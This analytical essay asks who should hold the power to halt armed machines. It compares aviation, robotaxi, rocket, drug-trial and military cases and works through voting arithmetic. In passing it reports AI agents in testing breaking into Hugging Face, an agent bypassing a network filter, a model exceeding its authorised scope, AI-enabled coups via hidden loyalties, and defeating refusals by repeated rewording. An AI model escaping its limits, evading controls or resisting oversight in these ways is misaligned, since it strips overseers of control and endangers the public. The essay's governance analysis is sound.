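On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases MCAS, software installed on every MAX, had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor.

On 11 March, China became the first country to order its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia did so the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. That day the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later. The FAA cited evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data, which suggested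 that the two flights had behaved alike.

American law lets the FAA issue emergency orders at once, without the usual notice. Aircraft already in the air finished their flights and then stayed on the ground.

The three days between the second crash and the American order probably added little risk. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, or about four times per million. The world fleet made about 8,600 flights a week, so even with no groundings anywhere, three days would have meant about 3,700 flights and a 1.5% chance of a third crash. The more harmful delay was the 132 days between the two crashes, when the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that the unrepaired fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

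The FAA is legally separate from Boeing, but it had delegated much of the work of certifying the MAX to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft. China had no such ties and was in a trade dispute with the United States, so it had less to lose by grounding an American aircraft. The regulators that moved first were willing to act before anyone had proved a common cause, though their data was no better than the FAA's. Acting early is easier with airliners than with air defences, because grounding an airliner leaves nobody undefended.

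### Regulators: Cruise in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. State rules let the department suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public or the company misrepresents safety information, and the department cited both grounds.

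The department took 22 days to act partly because it relied on Cruise for information. The two met the day after the accident. The department later said that it had seen video of the collision but not of the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that staff had tried to play it in full but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. During those 22 days, the rest of the fleet kept driving with the same instruction to pull over after a crash.

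Two months earlier, after a collision with a fire engine, the department had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise had agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. A state regulator can therefore reduce the potential harm while it investigates. But its authority ends at the state border, and Cruise kept its cars running in other states until it stopped them itself two days after the suspension.

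A regulator of police robots would have the same difficulty if its evidence came from the robots' cameras and the police force chose which recordings to hand over.

### The officer who can destroy a rocket

In July 1962 NASA launched Mariner 1 towards Venus. An antenna fault and a missing symbol in the guidance program produced wrong steering commands, and the rocket veered off course. Just under five minutes after launch, the range safety officer destroyed it with a radio command. A few seconds later the upper stage would have separated, and the command would no longer have worked.

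A range safety officer works for the launch range rather than the rocket's owner, and tracks the flight on the range's instruments. Before launch, the range draws lines on a map that the wreckage must not cross. If the predicted point of impact reaches a line, the officer destroys the rocket, without needing to know what went wrong or to ask the owner. The FAA can require such a system as a condition of a commercial launch licence.

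Because the criteria are clear, a computer can often apply them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has carried an automatic flight termination system since 2017. Such systems need testing. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the destruct charges went off, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, and SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight.

Some of this would transfer to an armed robot. A city could set a geographic boundary or a maximum number of shots, and give an officer outside the police force the power to lock any robot that exceeded either. But a geographic boundary cannot separate lawful arrests from unlawful ones.

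### Boards that stop medical trials

On 2 December 2006, Pfizer learned that the independent board monitoring its trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, had recommended stopping the trial. Among some 15,000 patients, 82 taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer ended the trial the same day and abandoned the drug, after spending around $800 million on it.

During such a trial, only the board and the statisticians who serve it see the results for each group. The doctors and the company don't, so they can't explain away a bad trend. The trial's designers set the board's stopping boundaries beforehand. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule with five looks at the data, a trial stops early for benefit at the first look only if the gap between the groups is 4.56 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. By the fifth look, 2.04 times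 is enough. Boards usually accept weaker evidence when the trend is towards harm. The gap of 31 deaths in the torcetrapib trial was about 2.7 times its standard error.

The board can only recommend a halt, and the company or public body that runs the trial decides. Sponsors nearly always comply, since a company that ignored the recommendation would face regulators, lawsuits and objections from its own doctors.

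American drug regulations require an independent monitoring board only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. No comparable rule protects people who encounter police robots on the street.

### Commanders and operators

The main written rules for American weapons are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

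Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

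These requirements are sensible but incomplete. The directive sets no limit on how long a halt may take. It doesn't require that operators always be able to communicate with the weapon, so a drone that has lost contact can comply by ending its own attack. A weapon that works as its commander intended meets the requirement even if the commander intended a crime. The laws of war still apply, but a commander who ignores them is unlikely to halt the weapon.

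Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. All of these officials work for the Pentagon, and the approval requirement is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

In 2003 the Patriot commanders had full legal authority to halt their own batteries, and they used it after both shootings. Because they were also fighting the war, they had a reason to keep the batteries firing, but the risk to their own pilots gave them a reason to stop.

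### Developers that pause themselves

AI companies can halt whatever runs on their own computers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

On 7 August OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased model Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped, for two weeks, a type of training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

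The September pause was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

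OpenAI gave something up by making these halts, so they weren't only for show. It could begin them without outside agreement, which saved time, but it can also end them without outside agreement. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Although OpenAI had better access to its agents' activity than anyone else, it identified them only after the victim had gone public.

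### A supplier that said no

A developer has much less power over software it has handed to a customer. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found this out in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

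American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

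On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

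**The Pentagon's case** came mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto". He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael warned that the company might switch Claude off or alter it while troops depended on it. That would be a serious objection if it were possible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, too little time to call a company for permission.

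Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. It supplies the model, but others run it. Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself. A new version is a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before putting it into service. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting violations.

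The government offered no evidence against this. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation in question. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually said that real-time access wasn't its "true concern".

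The argument about updates has some merit, since tests can miss a behaviour that waits for a later signal. But as Lin pointed out, many other suppliers could do the same, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

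The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

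*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, and that Claude had refused some government requests in the past. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The refusals that the government stressed before Lin were at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

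Henderson argued that Congress passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that contractors must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings can mostly stand together because they interpret different laws, but they conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

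On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

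### Was it a veto?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, puts the principle behind the Pentagon's position well. A company may decline the Pentagon's business, but AFPI argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a company with worse judgment could use the same veto to stop a lawful defence.

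On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may bring a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the officials had served under both parties.

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop anything already running, and Hegseth said that other suppliers were available, so "veto" is a poor description of the contract terms. The word fits better if a company trains its model to refuse. An unexpected refusal mid-attack could get soldiers killed, just as switching off a Patriot battery could. But if the supplier discloses the refusal and the army tests for it, commanders can plan around it or buy another product.

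The dispute also showed that a customer can be slow to halt software it depends on. Hegseth found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, but his department then allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Speed and independence compared

| Who halted | Case | How long it took | Independence from those who wanted to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | Mariner 1, 1962 | Under five minutes from launch | High: worked for the range |
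| Trial monitoring board | Torcetrapib, 2006 | Same day as the recommendation reached Pfizer | High, but the company made the final decision |
| Military commanders | Patriot, 2003 | Partial halt after the first shooting, near-total halt after the second | Low: they were running the war |
| FAA | 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | Moderate: relied on Boeing for much of its certification work |
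| California DMV | Cruise, 2023 | 22 days | High, but relied on Cruise's video |
| OpenAI | September 2026 pause | Up to 5 days | None |
| Anthropic | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Unable to halt | High, but the customer could punish it |

These are a few well-known cases, and their halt times aren't all measured from the same kind of event. Still, independence doesn't seem to slow a halt. The range officer was the fastest and among the most independent, because the range had settled the criteria before launch and had its own instruments. The regulators were slower mainly because they waited for evidence, some of it from the company they were judging.

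Machines that use force have no equivalent of the range officer. Commanders and operators can stop them quickly, but they answer to the authority that deployed them. If that authority is the danger, for example because it has ordered robots to clear a lawful protest, the outsiders who might object are mostly legislators and judges, who take weeks or months to act. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is quick for a court. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it didn't want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". That dispute was about a contract, and judges would probably be even more reluctant to order a weapon switched off in wartime.

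## Who should hold the authority to halt machines that use force?

Legislators can act within hours if the law gives them a simple question to vote on. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it. Some members climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

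The vote worked partly because the soldiers didn't try very hard to prevent it. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he hadn't done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Machines that obeyed might have sealed the building before the required 151 of the 300 members got inside. A legislature meant to halt such machines must be able to vote from anywhere, and its stop command must reach them without going through the president.

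### What a good holder needs

Whoever holds the authority to halt should be quick, well informed, independent of those who want the machines to continue, and accountable for the decision. They should also be hard to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Nobody has all of these qualities, because people close enough to the machine to be quick and well informed are usually not independent.

How quickly a machine must be halted depends on how quickly it does harm. The robot that shoots at umbrellas empties its magazine in a minute, so no outsider can stop it in time. If a software version wrongly injures one person a week, an inspector has time to look at recordings before deciding whether to halt it.

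Accountability can discourage necessary halts if the person with authority to halt a machine is punished for every mistaken halt and never for a missed one. On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may suspend flight operations without asking anyone. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish an honest mistake. Operators of armed robots would need the same protection.

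### Operators, commanders and heads of government

The operator is the only person who can limit an engagement that lasts seconds, so operators should be able to stop a machine without approval. An operator who misuses this authority disarms one robot, or perhaps ten. But operators often know little beyond what their screen shows, and they take orders from the people who may be causing the harm. Sometimes they can't reach the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within the law, points out that a military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. In that case only limits built in beforehand, such as a cap on the number of rounds, will help.

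A commander can tell whether three incidents in three towns are connected, and he knows who will be left unprotected if the machines stop. But he also wants to win, and may count a halt as a setback. The commanders of the Patriot missile batteries in 2003 would have had less reason to halt them if the victims had been strangers instead of their own side's pilots.

The head of government can weigh a halt against the needs of a whole war and stop the machines in every military command at once, and in a democracy voters can remove a leader who decides badly. This works reasonably well when the machines are faulty, since no president wants robots that shoot at harmless objects such as umbrellas. But if the president has ordered the robots to clear a lawful protest, nobody else has the authority to halt them.

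### Suppliers, inspectors and courts

The supplier knows the software best and may be the first to notice that several customers have the same fault, but it may find it harder to know how customers use the software. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wondered how Anthropic could monitor whether anyone was using its software for mass surveillance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants Congress to write the rules, argued that the dispute showed the limits of relying on a company to enforce constitutional and legal restrictions on the military.

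Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, also concludes that contract terms are no substitute for a proper system of governance. She writes that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly allows use only through the cloud and puts security-cleared OpenAI engineers inside the department. Depending on who runs the cloud, such an arrangement might give a supplier the technical power to stop its model, which Anthropic lacked. But nobody has published the contract, and the public can't vote out OpenAI's managers. A supplier would be more useful if the law required it to warn both the army and an independent inspector within hours of finding a fault, but gave it no power to act on the warning.

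An inspectorate could work like the range safety officer, using its own instruments and criteria written in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on whoever appoints and pays it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal departments, in one evening. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Inspectors with the power to halt armed machines would need fixed terms and a budget the government can't cut on its own.

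Courts are independent and have to give reasons. They can also act quickly; England's High Court, for example, has a duty judge on call at all hours. But judges wait for somebody to bring a case, and at three in the morning they would probably have only the police's account of what the robots were doing. Judges are also better at deciding whether a practice is lawful than whether a machine is malfunctioning.

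A legislature is suited to slower decisions about whole deployments. The German parliament must approve armed missions abroad and can withdraw its approval later. In an emergency, such as an attack, the government may send troops before asking for approval, but it must end the mission if parliament refuses. But a legislature is a weak check on a ruler whose party controls it.

### Foreign governments and international bodies

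Of all possible holders of the halt authority, a foreign one is the hardest for a ruler to dismiss but also for citizens to trust. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week after a quarrel between the two presidents, while Russia kept attacking. Ukraine relied on American intelligence, so Washington could weaken it without a kill switch. A country that let an ally halt its air defences would be exposed to worse pressure of the same kind.

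An international body might be less partisan, but none has this power, and governments can't yet agree even on much weaker rules. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the UN convention on conventional weapons gave their experts two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it will be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them and could block them because the convention decides by consensus.

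### The power that stops a tyrant can disarm a government

The 1957 school crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, is a good argument against giving outsiders the power to halt machines that use force. That September, Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a white high school, in defiance of the federal courts. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. If the troops under Eisenhower's command had been machines and Faubus had been able to halt them, he would surely have done so and justified it as a defence of local democracy.

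Seoul supports the opposite conclusion. There the president was the danger, and a power he didn't control saved the Assembly. No single arrangement handles both cases correctly and automatically, because the machines can't tell which side is acting legitimately, as Eisenhower was. Somebody has to judge, and anyone given that job will sometimes be wrong or dishonest.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the risks differ from machine to machine. An air defence battery is little use for arresting the opposition, and switching it off may expose a city to attack. A police robot can arrest people, but if it stops, human officers can take over much of its work. An outside halt therefore makes most sense for machines that work among a government's own citizens and least sense for missile defences.

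The same armed drone can guard a border one day and fly over the capital the next, so the outside halt should depend on where a machine is, not on its type. But an invaded country needs its drones at home, and any law would have to make an exception for invasion. A ruler will then claim that exception without an invasion, much as Yoon justified martial law partly by the threat from North Korea. The exception should therefore begin only once the legislature, or a body it chose beforehand, confirms an invasion.

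### Counting votes

Several holders can share the authority, and the number who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose five holders judge independently. Each fails to call for a halt in 30% of real emergencies, and wrongly calls for one 2% of the time when nothing is wrong.

If any one of them may halt the machines, a real emergency gets through only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or 0.24%. The chance of a false halt is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If three must agree, the machines carry on whenever two or fewer call for a halt:

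0.3^5 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 16.3%

False halts almost disappear. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the ruler controls three of the holders, or if an enemy has bribed one.

| Holders who must agree | Real emergency missed | False halt | Emergency missed if the ruler controls three | False halt if an enemy controls one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.24% | 9.6% | 9% | 100% |
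| Two | 3.1% | 0.38% | 51% | 7.8% |
| Three | 16.3% | under 0.01% | 100% | 0.23% |

Requiring two votes to halt looks like a good compromise. Suppose there are 200 tense nights for every real emergency. Requiring two votes instead of one then avoids about 18 false halts per emergency and raises the chance of missing the emergency by just under three percentage points. That is worthwhile unless a missed emergency is more than about 650 times as bad as a false halt. Requiring three votes instead of two avoids less than one further false halt and adds 13 points to the chance of a miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about six times as bad. For machines that could help someone seize power, the ratio is probably between six and 650, which favours two votes. For air defence in wartime, where a false halt may lead to the loss of a city, three votes could be right.

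These figures assume that the five holders decide independently, which fails if one person appoints them all. If the appointees always decide alike, they act as a single holder and miss 30% of emergencies under any rule. Brooker describes the same problem with servers in one building. If the emergency is an order from the ruler who appointed them, they may miss it every time. Even a small risk of this outweighs the rest of the calculation. With a 10% chance that all five do as the ruler wants, the any-one rule misses 10.2% of emergencies instead of 0.24%.

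A better panel would have five members, one chosen by the government and the others by, for example, the courts, the opposition, the regions and a professional body. If the government's member never votes for a halt and two votes are needed, the panel misses 8.4% of emergencies. The members also need separate sources of information, because one doctored police video can mislead all five if they all rely on it.

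America's nuclear missiles use a similar voting rule, designed so that some crews' refusals don't prevent a launch. Five crews share each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch them. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81% of the time. A unanimity rule is the opposite extreme. If all 128 states in the weapons convention had to approve a halt, and each independently did so 99% of the time, the halt would be approved 28% of the time.

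### Easy to stop, harder to restart

If one person could stop the machines but several had to agree to restart them, the machines would be stopped in nearly every emergency and most false alarms would be corrected afterwards. Suppose any one of the five may halt, three must agree to restart, and the person who called the halt never changes their mind. At least three of the other four will then vote to restart after 99.8% of false alarms, but they will also wrongly do so in 8.4% of real emergencies. Requiring all four to agree reduces wrongful restarts to 0.8%, but leaves 8% of false halts in place after the first vote.

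If any one member can halt the machines, a member could keep halting them. The rules could allow each member one solo halt a month, after which a second member must join. An enemy who had bribed a member would still get one halt and would use it when it invaded.

The length of a halt therefore matters. In 2003 Iraq made nine missile attacks in about 30 days. At that rate, the chance of a missile arriving was about 0.2% in any ten minutes and about 26% in a whole day. For air defence, a halt that one person can order, and that expires after ten minutes unless a second authorised person renews it, would give people time to think at little risk, provided the enemy doesn't know about it.

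A halt that expires after ten minutes unless renewed is weak against a ruler who controls police robots, because he can wait it out or arrest the people who could renew it. It would be safer for the robots' permission to operate to expire instead, so that they lock themselves unless the legislature renews it. America's constitution has a similar rule for its army, since Congress may not vote money for it for more than two years at a time. A lapsing permission works even if nobody is free to press a button. It can also fail badly, because an attack that stopped the legislature from meeting would eventually switch the robots off. With two years between renewals that danger is remote, but a ruler could do a lot of harm in that time, so a lapsing permission can only supplement a faster halt.

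### Machines that refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. Machines that replace soldiers would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems built to be loyal to a leader, systems with loyalties that someone has hidden in them, and a small group having sole access to the strongest AI.

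Most of their remedies are preventive. Developers would train systems not to help with coups, and auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can direct enough machines to seize power.

How well dividing control among commanders prevents a coup depends on how many machines the coup needs. Suppose ten commanders have 1,000 robots each, and each independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot. If it takes 5,000 robots to seize the capital, the chance that enough commanders join is about 0.16%. If it takes 2,000, the chance is 26%. Nobody knows how many it would actually take. Training machines not to help with coups is difficult because they would have to recognise one, and after a disputed election each side would say that the other was seizing power.

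The idea of a machine that refuses orders is older than current AI. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) discusses "rebel agents", which refuse an order, and explain the refusal, if carrying it out would do harm that the person giving it did not foresee. It sketches a design in which one part ranks the possible actions and another checks them against a set of norms.

Language models can already refuse crude requests. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused over 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls such refusals encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they would last in longer exchanges, under deliberate attack or when the model acts with more freedom.

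Even a 98% refusal rate is poor protection against someone persistent. If each rewording of an unlawful order independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed 64% of the time. In practice, people also get better at rewording. The prompts were also openly illegal, whereas a ruler would more likely order robots to "secure the building against armed intruders". To recognize that order as unlawful, a robot outside the National Assembly in Seoul would have had to know that the people climbing the fence were Assembly members.

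The Pentagon worries about the opposite mistake, in which a system fails to engage. A model that wrongly refuses one lawful order in 50 would refuse 200 out of 10,000, and since the machines share a model, many might refuse the same order at once. No one can hold a machine responsible for refusing, either. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, governments have affirmed that accountability can't be transferred to machines. Sending each refusal straight to a person outside the chain of command would help, because that person could confirm or overrule it and would answer for the choice. This review would be too slow in a fight but feasible for an order to clear a square.

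### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have mostly proposed to keep the authority to halt with commanders and strengthen it. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three bills from 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorisation. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force by AI-enabled weapons, and would provide for records for later review and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

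*US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that Schiff wants people in the chain of command to bear responsibility for lethal technology. Naming a commander makes it clear whom to blame. But if that commander gives the unlawful order, the whistleblower channel is the only one of these measures that quickly alerts anyone else, and a report can't stop the order until someone with authority reads it.

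The Senate Armed Services Committee put a broader framework into its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what it would require of autonomous weapons:

- supervision by human operators, and a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the controllers, and records of how the system selected targets
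- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer rewrite it alone. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. As described, the framework requires a way to stop every weapon but gives nobody outside the military the right to stop one.

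Congress had already taken a smaller step in its previous annual defence bill. If the Pentagon waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, it must tell Congress why and for how long. Toh calls this "the bare minimum". The requirement might deter a careless waiver, but it doesn't let Congress block one.

The Senate text isn't law. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final version. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, as next in line to chair the Senate committee. If negotiators drop the framework this year, it could well return.

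### One engagement, one version or the whole fleet

Much of the disagreement about who should hold the authority to halt these machines comes from treating it as one power. Stopping an engagement, withdrawing a software version and standing down a fleet differ in speed, in what is lost by using them, and in the damage a dishonest holder could do, so it makes sense to give these powers to different people.

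The operator and any commander above them should be able to stop a single engagement without permission, and nobody higher up should be able to disable the operator's stop. For police robots, a nearby officer should also be able to stop the engagement. Misusing this authority would do so little harm that there is little reason to require a second person to agree.

An inspectorate seems the best body to hold the power to withdraw a version. It would act on triggers fixed before the release, such as two wrongful injuries that the police can't explain within a day. The units would go back to the previous version, so the city or the front would keep most of its protection, and the army or police could appeal while the old version ran. If the old version also had a dangerous flaw, the inspectorate would have to choose between two bad versions, and it should consult the supplier and the commanders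 first. The Senate committee also wants a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems, in charge of training and doctrine. That command might be well placed to carry out withdrawals, but its importance would depend on robots being in use, so it shouldn't be the only body that can order them.

The power to halt the whole fleet is the one most worth stealing. For missile defences, it should probably stay with the military and the head of government, with the legislature able to end the deployment over days or weeks. For armed machines among the public, any two members of a five-person panel could halt the fleet for a day, after which the legislature would decide whether to continue the halt. The government could still use human police during the halt. This arrangement would have protected the Assembly in Seoul from machines if two panel members had been reachable. It would also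 sometimes stop a government that was in the right, and people harmed by the halt would have good reason to complain.

These powers do little if the ruler's engineers can disconnect the receiver for the stop command. The inspectorate could check for this by halting ten randomly chosen robots every month, without warning. If the engineers had disconnected the receivers in a fifth of the fleet, inspectors would have an 89% chance each month of finding at least one robot that didn't stop. If the engineers had disconnected only 1%, the chance would be about 10%, and in a fleet of 10,000 that 1% is 100 armed robots that nobody outside the government can stop.
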